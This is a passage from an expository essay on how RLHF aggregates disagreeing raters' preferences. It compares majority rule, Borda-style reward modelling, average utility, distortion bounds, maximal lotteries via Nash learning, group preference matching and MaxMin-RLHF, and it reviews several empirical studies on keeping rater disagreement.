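| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | about −0.09 |
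| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The rater prefers A to C and C to B, but the trained scores put B above C. A is far from both B and C, mostly along the first feature, so a large weight on that feature greatly reduces the loss on two of the three comparisons. B and C are so close that the loss on their comparison is about 0.7 whatever the weights are. The lowest total loss is about 1.34, with nearly all the weight on the first feature. Any weights that rank all three answers correctly give a total loss of at least 1.49.

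Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. This limit can arise from disagreement among raters, without anyone imposing it. If some raters prefer answer A to B and others prefer B to A, training penalizes a large gap between the two scores, whichever answer scores higher. This keeps the weights small, and comparisons between very different answers have the most influence on how training sets them.

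Better data solves only part of the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear scores respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the two answers are always the same distance apart, and at least two raters have different preferences. But the scores can still differ from the majority ranking. In their example, one bloc of raters cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. When the blocs are almost equal in size, the trained weights fall between them instead of matching the larger bloc. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault, since a strict majority rule would switch abruptly from one bloc's preferences to the other's when a bloc's share crosses 50%.

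These theorems are about raw votes, so converting the votes to majority labels before training avoids some of the failures. In the polynomial example, majority labels would agree perfectly with the first feature, and training could reduce the loss towards zero by continually increasing that feature's weight. But developers often limit the size of the weights for other reasons, or stop training early. The one-rater example shows that a limit on the weights can cause an error even when there is no disagreement, so the same problem can arise with majority labels.

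Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that unanimity can fail for a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its size and weights. They conjecture that it can also fail for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

None of the papers behind these methods and theorems reports a test on a reward model as large as those in deployed systems. Xiao and colleagues, Ge and colleagues, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove theorems, and the largest experiment uses 500 Habermas Machine elections. The wide use of majority labels shows only that the method is practical. To test whether it works, a developer could collect many votes per pair of answers on prompts held out of training, then count how often the reward model's top answer loses a majority vote to another answer.

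## The case for averaging instead of majority rule

Supporters of averaging object when a narrow majority with weak preferences overrides a large minority with strong ones, even after a fair vote. They want the target to reflect how strongly raters feel and how many find an answer at least acceptable, as well as which side is larger. Ordinary reward-model training already averages in one sense, since in the ideal case it ranks answers by their Borda scores.

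### Why Bradley–Terry training gives the Borda ranking

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a single prompt. They assume that the training data give P(y ≻ z), the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, for every pair of answers, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over the answers z that the developer draws for comparison.

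The proof works like the one for majority labels, with vote shares in place of wins. At the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, the average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) over z equals the Borda score of y. The fitted scores therefore predict each answer's overall win rate correctly, even if they are wrong about particular pairs. The average of σ is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation for this average in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

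The Borda ranking can differ from the majority ranking with only five raters. Suppose three rank the answers A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. The table shows how many raters prefer each row's answer to each column's, and the scores that Bradley–Terry training gives with C's score set to 0.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda total | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
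| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

A wins both of its contests by 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda total. The trained scores imply that B has a 58% chance of beating A, although only 40% of the raters prefer B to A.

A supporter of averaging would say that B deserves to win because no rater puts it last, while two of the five put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring this kind of broad acceptability over a narrower majority. They also mention the classic criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A supporter of majority rule would say that B leads because of its 5–0 win over C, which is irrelevant to the choice between A and B.

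### Three kinds of average

"Averaging" can mean choosing the answer with the best Borda score, the answer with the highest average utility (a number for how much a rater likes an answer), or the raters' mean ideal point. These targets often differ.

In the five-rater example, suppose each rater gives their favourite a utility of 1 and their last choice 0. A's average utility is then 0.6. B's average depends on how much the three raters who rank it second like it. If they give it 0.9, B averages 0.94, but if they give it 0.1, B averages 0.46. The rankings and Borda totals are the same in both cases.

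Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally common types of rater:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. It is also the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by about 50.3% to 49.7%. The objection that the majority target doesn't account for how strongly raters feel therefore applies to the Borda ranking here as well.

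The mean ideal point has the highest average utility if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. Let aᵢ be rater i's ideal point and ā the mean of all the ideal points. For any answer x,

average of (x − aᵢ)² = (x − ā)² + average of (aᵢ − ā)²

The second term doesn't depend on x, and the first is smallest when x = ā. In Pool B, where 52 raters are at 2 and 48 at 8, the average squared distance is 17.28 at the median of 2 and 8.99 at the mean of 4.88. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance rather than squared distance, the median is best.

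The formula also works when answers differ in several dimensions, where there may be no median that beats every other answer. Caplin and Nalebuff give conditions under which no other answer can win a 64% majority against the mean rater's favourite. Those conditions can fail if raters form two blocs. If 70 raters are at 2 and 30 are at 8, the mean is 3.8, and the answer at 2 beats the answer at 3.8 by 70 to 30.

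The Borda rule selects the compromise in the five-rater example, but the answer with the highest Borda score isn't always close to the mean. Suppose the developer compares the eleven whole-number answers from 0 to 10 equally often in Pool B. The answer at 2 has the highest Borda score, winning about 62% of its comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The answer at 5 is nearest to the mean, but it wins only 50% and comes seventh.

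### When raters choose with some randomness

Black's theorem assumes that raters always choose the answer they like better, however small the difference. Hinich (1977), in *Equilibrium in spatial voting*, studied elections in which candidates choose their positions to attract votes, and argued that the median result is an artifact of this kind of assumption. Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, summarise Hinich's result as showing that when voters choose probabilistically, the median is an equilibrium only under an exact symmetry that a slight change would break.

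We can see why in Pool B. Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and utility is minus the squared distance. Compare the answer at 2 with a slightly more cautious one at 2.1. The 52 raters at 2 barely notice the difference and choose almost at random. The 48 raters at 8 gain 1.19 in utility from the extra caution, so they choose 2.1 about 77% of the time. The answer at 2.1 therefore beats the median answer with about 63% of the votes.

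When two answers are very similar, the chance of choosing one over the other is close to one half plus a quarter of the utility difference, so the answer with the higher average utility wins the vote. With squared distances, the mean therefore beats every answer close enough to it, but not necessarily distant ones. In the same example, the answer at 2 beats the mean by 52% to 48%, because the utility gaps are so large that nearly everyone chooses reliably. If we divide all the utilities by ten, which makes choices noisier, the mean wins by about 61% to 39%.

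*Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) reaches a related result without relying on random choice. If voters have even slight preferences between the candidates themselves, no position near the median is a pure-strategy equilibrium. If those preferences are strong enough, the outcome can, under certain conditions, be close to one that maximises a form of total utility. Raters judging caution may be in a similar position, because one answer may also be better written than the other.

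How much this supports averaging depends on why raters choose randomly. If they choose almost at random because they hardly care, their votes should arguably count for less. But if they are tired or careless, the developer may want to know what they would have chosen with more thought, and Black's theorem then applies again.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

A vote share gives some information about how strongly raters feel, but not enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility. *Distortion* measures how much average utility a rule can lose as a result. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the rule may achieve only half of the best possible average utility.

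Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers x to y with probability σ( β( u(x) − u(y) ) ). Here β measures how reliably raters choose and is unrelated to the weight of the training penalty. With the largest possible utility gap, a rater chooses the better answer 73% of the time if β = 1 and over 99% if β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater judges one pair, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

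(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited raters. For large β this is about β/2.

Their proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. With β = 5, suppose about 4.8% of raters give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The rest give A 0 and every other answer 0.02. Each comparison then splits 50–50, so the votes don't reveal which answer is A. But A's average utility is 0.048, about 2.5 times the others' 0.019. Strong preferences count for too little because the probability curve flattens. A utility gap of 0.02 raises a rater's chance of choosing the preferred answer 2.5 percentage points above 50%, while a gap of 1, which is 50 times as large, raises it only 49 points.

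The next table gives the best guarantees for three rules when training can choose any answer. The maximal lottery, the mix of answers that no other mix beats in expected votes, achieves the lowest possible distortion. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) provides all the Copeland figures and the Borda figures at β = 5 and 10. The Borda figure at β = 1 uses the earlier bound by Gölz and colleagues, which is tighter when β is below about 3.8.

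| Rule | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Borda | 1.17 | 5.07 | 10.00 |
| Copeland | 2.16 | 5.07 | 10.00 |

For large β, Borda and Copeland have the same upper bound, and both can come close to it. This weakens the utilitarian argument for Borda over majority rule. A further argument for majority rule is that the maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, so the lowest guarantee in the table applies to the Condorcet winner too.

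These guarantees require voters' choices to be noisy. Alipour and Goyal contrast them with the classical model, in which voters always rank options by utility. In that model, Borda and Copeland have no finite bound, while plurality, which counts only first choices, does as well as any rule that doesn't use randomness, up to a constant factor. When choices are noisy, plurality does much worse than Borda and Copeland.

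Real training also limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and standard RLHF can then do far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where its distortion grows exponentially with β. With β = 10, a version of their example works like this:

- One rater in 5,000 gives answer B a utility of 1 and answers A and C 0. The others give C 1, A 0.1 and B 0.
- Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. Both almost always lose to it, but the tiny minority makes B win slightly more often than A.
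- The starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on changes prevents training from making it common. Training therefore has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B.

A's average utility is 0.1 and B's is 0.0002, so the model achieves one five-hundredth of the average utility it could have. If the two answers in each comparison aren't drawn independently, in some cases no function of β limits the loss. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the model as a game between policies, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings.

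*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the starting model produces. In the example, C appears in nearly every comparison but almost never in the model's output. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, the paper shows that distortion grows roughly as β·B in a representative range of penalty strengths, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Without a mismatch, RLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers can therefore avoid the worst cases by asking raters to compare answers from the model they are about to train.

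These worst cases may be a poor guide to ordinary training. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If every utility in the 4.8% example were 0.5 higher, nobody's choices would change, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.06.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion on real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and had everyone choose the coffee they rated higher, a case where the theory gives no finite guarantee. Nash learning still had an average distortion of only 1.28 for whichever of six groups did worst, so that group got roughly 78% of the utility it could have had. But serving each coffee a quarter of the time did better, at 1.12. Training for the whole population raised average utility while lowering it for several groups. A higher average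 can therefore hide the kind of loss to a minority that people criticise in majority rule.

### What averaging requires developers to know about raters

Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is the natural target for a model that has to serve everyone. Comparisons show only the differences between a rater's utilities, so adding the same amount to all of that rater's utilities fits the data equally well. This can change which answer has the highest minimum or product of utilities across raters, but not which has the highest sum. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only weighted sums give a consistent ranking. Equal weights are the obvious choice if no rater deserves more influence.

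They also prove that a developer can't learn this average from any number of anonymous labels, because different sets of utilities can produce the same vote shares but have different averages.

A developer can learn the sum of raters' utility gaps if every type of rater labels each pair of answers. Suppose three raters have utility gaps Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ between two answers. The odds that all three choose the first answer, compared with all three choosing the second, are e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃). The developer can therefore train on the unanimous labels alone.

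But unanimous labels are rare on the questions where averaging matters most. If two raters have gaps of +4 and −3, they agree only about 6% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the model directly and that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which raters disagree. In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text, reward models trained on unanimous labels matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for anonymous labels. But the researchers sampled the simulated raters repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with people.

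Some options are less demanding. If the developer knows which two labels came from the same person, it can estimate how much raters' preferences vary and partly correct the training loss. If it can identify the types of rater and has the resources for the extra training, it can also train a separate reward model for each type and average the models' scores. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of types under certain conditions, and other work that uses raters' response times as a clue to how strongly they feel.

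### Replies from the majority side

Many of the majority side's objections apply only to the Borda ranking. That ranking depends on which answers the developer compares, as the extra answer at 9 showed in Pool B, and on how often each answer appears. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers where raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. They also estimated each group's utilities from its responses to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the comparison probability between options was enough to alter the ranking. These are opinion surveys, so the rate may differ for answers from AI models.

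Near-duplicate answers, which language models often produce, cause a similar problem. In the five-rater example, suppose the model writes three paraphrases of A, and raters are evenly split between any two of the four versions. Each version of A then has a Borda total of 13.5 and B has 13, so A moves ahead of B even though its 3–2 majority over B hasn't changed.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight when many others are like it. If each version of A counts as a quarter of an answer, B returns to first place. The method requires a measure of how similar two answers are, so the developer still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate. It also assumes that small changes to an answer change the vote shares only slightly, which may not hold if one word turns a correct dose into a dangerous one.

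Average utility avoids these problems, but it requires comparing how strongly different people feel. The distortion results assume that β is the same for everyone. A rater who chooses half as reliably as another may care half as much or may be careless. The choices look the same in both cases, so estimating utilities from them can give careful raters more influence than careless ones with equally strong views.

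Majority rule may also achieve the highest average utility without measuring anyone's feelings. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) gives a condition on how utilities vary across the population under which a Condorcet winner exists and maximises total utility. Pivato shows that large populations will very probably meet this condition if people's utilities come from certain plausible random processes. But a pool with two organised blocs may not meet it. In Pool B, if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the average loss is almost twice as high at the Condorcet winner as at the mean.

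## The case for more than one winning answer

Under the majority and averaging targets, each prompt has one best answer, but a developer could instead train a model to give several answers in chosen proportions. Some researchers recommend this as a fair way to choose when majorities contradict one another. Others want a model's answers to reflect the raters' disagreement even when one answer would win every vote.

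### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a mix of answers that no other mix beats in expected votes. We can find one by imagining a game in which two players each secretly name an answer and the raters vote between the two. A player's payoff is the margin, the votes for their own answer minus the votes for the other player's. Players may also pick at random, with any probabilities they like. A player who uses a maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is an equilibrium.

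Take the majority cycle with three raters, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the lottery's probabilities. It must at least break even against each answer:

- Against A: p_C − p_B ≥ 0
- Against B: p_A − p_C ≥ 0
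- Against C: p_B − p_A ≥ 0

So p_C is at least p_B, which is at least p_A, which is at least p_C. All three must be equal, so each answer gets a probability of one third.

The shares are unequal if the margins are. In a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 100 raters have these rankings:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
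| 30 | C > A > B |
| 25 | B > C > A |
| 15 | B > A > C |

A beats B by 20 votes, B beats C by 40, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A 57% of the time, C 29% and B 14%. B is given least often even though it is the favourite of 40 raters, more than any other answer. This is because the lottery guards against losing head-to-head votes and doesn't give answers in proportion to how many raters like them best.

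*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the rule partly because it needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect. Unlike the Borda ranking, it also handles near-duplicates well, because paraphrases of A split A's probability and the other answers keep theirs.

### Training toward the lottery

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, turns this game into a training procedure:

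1. The developer trains a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. Because it doesn't give each answer a score, it can represent a majority cycle.
2. Two language models, or two copies of one, answer the same prompts.
3. Training makes each of them more likely to give answers that the preference model expects to beat the other's.

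The goal is the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random rater prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. *Jackpot!* proves that the solution is a maximal lottery. Vote shares convert directly to margins (a 60% share is a margin of 20 percentage points), so a strategy that never loses on one never loses on the other. The result still holds if indifferent raters choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever answer comes first, the developer has to shuffle the order.

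The proof leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, training stops somewhere between the starting model and the lottery.

*Jackpot!* also reports a small experiment with Gemma 2, an open model with two billion parameters. The prompt always asked for a favourite colour, with at most three possible answers. For each simulated population, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons and trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play version of Nash learning.

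One population had the same split as the earlier five-rater example, where A is the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner. RLHF put almost all the probability on B, while self-play put it on A. Without the third colour, RLHF also produced A. In a population with a majority cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. RLHF always produced green, although nothing in the preferences favoured green over the others.

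This confirms that training can reach the lottery with three one-word answers and simulated raters. The experiment doesn't test whether the method still works for a general model, which has to choose among a vast number of long answers and whose preference model will have been trained on very few of the possible pairs.

### When one bloc still takes everything

A maximal lottery mixes answers only if there is no Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove this for Nash learning when no two answers tie and the penalty shrinks toward zero. The argument has two parts:

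- Suppose there is a Condorcet winner. Any lottery that sometimes gives another answer loses on average to an opponent who always names the winner. So the only maximal lottery names the winner every time.
- Suppose the maximal lottery always gives one answer. No other answer can beat it, and there are no ties, so it beats every other answer and is the Condorcet winner.

The lottery can give a single answer every time even when there is a majority cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the lottery always gives the fourth. If there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery mixes at least three answers, but it can still leave out some answers in the cycle.

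In Pool B, with 52 raters at 2 and 48 at 8, the lottery gives the answer at 2 every time, so the 48 get the same result as under the majority target. The lottery's guarantee on average utility doesn't ensure that the answer they prefer is ever chosen.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that if a fixed number of raters rank the answers partly at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls toward zero as the number of answers grows. Pool B's raters instead have single-peaked preferences, so there is a Condorcet winner however many answers the developer adds along the scale. How much the lottery helps minorities therefore depends on how often real raters' majorities form cycles.

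### Matching the raters' shares

Xiao and colleagues propose a target, group preference matching, that would give the 48 raters in Pool B a share of the trained model's answers. It starts from a simpler idea for raters whose votes fit the Bradley–Terry model: if 60% of them prefer one answer to another, the trained model should produce those two answers in the ratio 60 to 40.

When the votes don't fit, as in a majority cycle, the developer divides the raters into groups whose votes do, works out the matching proportions for each group, and averages them:

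p* = (n₁/n) · p₁ + (n₂/n) · p₂ + … + (n_K/n) · p_K

The n raters are divided into K groups. Group k has n_k raters, and p_k is the distribution of answers that matches their preferences. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every rater ranks all the answers, at least one valid division exists, and all valid divisions lead to the same p*.

The simplest division puts each rater in a group of one. Such a group always gets its favourite, so p* is the share of raters who rank each answer first. Xiao and colleagues suggest these shares as a practical approximation, since the developer then doesn't need to identify groups. Answering in these proportions is equivalent to drawing a rater at random and giving that rater's favourite answer, a rule called random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues use it as their main example of a rule that gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences.

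The targets can differ a great deal:

| Raters | Maximal lottery | Group preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pool A | Always 5 | 2: 45%, 5: 10%, 8: 45% |
| Pool B | Always 2 | 2: 52%, 8: 48% |
| Three-rater cycle | A, B, C: one third each | A, B, C: one third each |
| 100 raters in a cycle | A: 57%, B: 14%, C: 29% | A: 30%, B: 40%, C: 30% |

In Pool A, the compromise at 5 beats every other answer, but under matching the model would give it only one time in ten, because few raters like it best.

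Ordinary reward modelling can miss these proportions. In the five-rater example, 60% of raters rank A first, 40% rank B first and none rank C first. If the three answers start out equally likely and the training penalty has a weight of 1, the model trained on the fitted scores gives A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. Xiao and colleagues would fix this by replacing the votes in the loss for each pair of answers with p*ᵢ / (p*ᵢ + p*ⱼ), which is answer i's share of the pair's total target probability. The fitted scores would then reproduce p*.

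Estimating p* is difficult because pairwise votes don't determine it. If half the raters rank A > B > C and the other half rank C > B > A, all three pairs split 50–50 and B is nobody's favourite. If half rank B > A > C and the other half C > A > B, the pairs again split 50–50, but A is nobody's favourite. A developer with only anonymous comparisons can't tell these two pools of raters apart. The developer would have to ask raters for their favourite answer, and raters can choose only from the answers they see.

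### How training amplifies a majority

As the earlier example with a 52–48 split showed, the reinforcement-learning step can nearly wipe out a minority even when the scores are right. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general version for choices between two answers. If a share p of raters prefers answer y, the best policy under the usual objective satisfies

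π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β the weight of the training penalty, as before. The other answer gets the same formula with 1 − p. When β is below 1, this raises the raters' shares to a high power. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the model gives the majority's answer if both answers start out equally likely.

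| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

This happens because the penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and rewards it for spreading its answers widely. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from raters therefore also lowers the reward for variety.

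Slocum and colleagues separate the two jobs in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

maximise the average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its answers more evenly. H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives answers that are improbable under the starting model. Setting α equal to β gives back the usual objective. For two answers, the best policy is now

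π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

With α = 1, the method uses the raters' shares unchanged, and a small β limits the influence of the starting model. If β is 0.1, starting odds of 9 to 1 count as only about 1.25 to 1. But with more than two answers, the results are only as proportional as the reward scores. In the five-rater example, the method would still sometimes give C, although no rater ranks C first.

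Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. For a given level of quality, the resulting model's answers were usually more varied than those of a conventionally trained model sampled at a higher temperature, the standard way to make output more random. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, the method did 10% better than standard training, but standard training did best on easy and medium problems.

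Quality eventually fell as variety rose, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the labels may be one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their training datasets, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority removes mistakes. Their main experiments measured variety, problem-solving and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but don't show that a trained model can reproduce the shares of opinion in a rater pool.

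### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach, used in MaxMin-RLHF, is to choose the answer that is best for the least satisfied group. In Pool B, this would be the answer at 5, three points from each bloc. It would still be 5 if one bloc had 99 raters and the other had one. This target doesn't preserve disagreement, since everyone gets the same answer, but it keeps the larger bloc from getting its preferred answer just because it has more raters.

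*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, Nash learning and maximal lotteries among methods that make the rule for combining preferences more explicit. It adds that some of these connections still rest on preprints and aren't settled practice.

### Experiments on keeping disagreement

An experiment by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, provides the most direct evidence about training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and in 85% of cases they didn't all give the same rating.

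The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
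|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging achieved about 85% of that gain even though, like majority voting, it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number. Most of the benefit therefore came from something other than keeping the disagreement. It may be that averages and full ratings both reflect how toxic each rater found an answer, while a majority vote ignores raters outside the majority.

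The result is also weak evidence for or against a median target, which Ali and colleagues didn't test. If two of three raters give the same rating, that rating is both the majority choice and the median. But if they give 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4 even though there is no majority.

Lower toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to what raters want. A model could score well while being more cautious than most of the pool would like. For a general model, the experiment shows that how a developer merges ratings can greatly affect behaviour. It doesn't show which method represents people best, and it covers only small models and one kind of prompt.

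*Hidden Consensus* examines the step before training, when people judge AI answers. Twenty people in Malaysia took part, with three of them judging each of 107 prompts. For each prompt, they saw three AI answers and could accept as many as they liked. In 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70%), the person accepted more than one answer. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A training method that keeps only the top answer would discard the other acceptable ones.

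The paper illustrates this with the year of Malaysia's independence. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, so it is weaker evidence of shared views than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers. There is other evidence that participants weren't accepting answers indiscriminately. They gave written reasons, and those who accepted more answers matched the majority about as often as those who accepted fewer.

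People who accept two answers may also strongly prefer one of them, and the researchers didn't train a model. The study shows that a forced choice can hide answers that people would be content with. This could even help the case for a single winner, because if most people accept several answers, choosing one of those leaves fewer people dissatisfied than a table of first choices would suggest.

The third experiment is less favourable to keeping disagreement. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model, to classify the posts:

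- One learned from the majority label.
- One learned from the shares of votes, such as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive.
- One learned to predict 106 individual labellers separately and then averaged the predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence in errors at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
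| Vote shares | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Individual labellers | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Keeping the disagreement made the models less confident in their wrong predictions but no more accurate on disputed posts. However, the accuracy score compares each prediction with only one label per post, so it doesn't measure how well a model learned the minority's view. On agreement with a minority labeller on disputed posts, the two alternatives scored 31% and the majority-label model 29%.

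Muhumuza and colleagues also looked at the words that labellers highlighted to justify their choices. When one person chose "hate speech" and another "offensive", they highlighted substantially overlapping words 73% of the time. This suggests that many labellers relied on the same words but put the boundary between the two categories in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm, which would also give a developer the single scale that a median needs.

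Their models classify posts rather than write answers, and the researchers didn't test RLHF. The lesson for a general model is that training may lose extra detail in the labels. Even the model that predicted each labeller separately still averaged those predictions at the end.

### Why a developer might still want one answer

Supporters of the majority target can reply that many prompts need one answer. Suppose 80% of raters say correctly that a drug is dangerous with alcohol and 20% say it is safe. A model that matched those shares would give one user in five dangerous advice. The amplification that Slocum and colleagues describe is useful in this case because it nearly eliminates the wrong answer. So a developer who wants proportional answers must first separate questions of fact from questions of value, as Coyne's models of the raters' role also require.

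On questions of value, random answers can seem arbitrary to the people who receive them. Two users with the same question about a medicine might get opposite levels of caution, for no reason connected with either of them. Matching the shares also gives fewer users the answer they prefer, though it spreads the disappointment more evenly. If users divide as the raters do in Pool B, the majority target gives 52% of them their preferred answer, while matching does so for only about 50%, because a user and the randomly chosen answer often come from different blocs. With an 80–20 split, the figures are 80% and 68%.

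Randomness also fails to enforce caution. If a model gives the permissive answer 52% of the time, a user who asks five times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. The 48 raters who wanted more caution would then have little influence on what persistent users see.

The reply about arbitrariness is weaker when majorities form a cycle. Every answer then loses to another, so always picking the same one is arbitrary too, as RLHF's choice of green was in the colour experiment. A lottery at least treats the answers equally when the cycle is symmetrical.

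Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for giving each user the answer that suits them, which would avoid leaving the choice to chance. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the whole pool becomes direct and serves the 40% badly. It serves someone who is also in the minority on formality and detail even worse. A personalised model could learn what each user likes from past conversations or stated preferences.

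Gârbacea accepts that personalisation creates risks, including filter bubbles and psychological manipulation, and would keep safety limits that no user can change. Because these limits must be the same for everyone, people who disagree about where to set them still need a rule for choosing one answer. In the medicine example, a developer could let users choose how many warnings they see, but would still have to decide which warnings no one can switch off.

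Methods that protect groups also need someone to decide who belongs to which group. Suppose one of the 48 cautious raters in Pool B moves from 8 to 10. If that rater stays in the cautious bloc and the developer measures each bloc's average distance from the answer, the best answer for the worst-off bloc is about 5.02. If the developer treats that rater as a separate group, the best answer for the worst-off group is 6, almost a full point higher.

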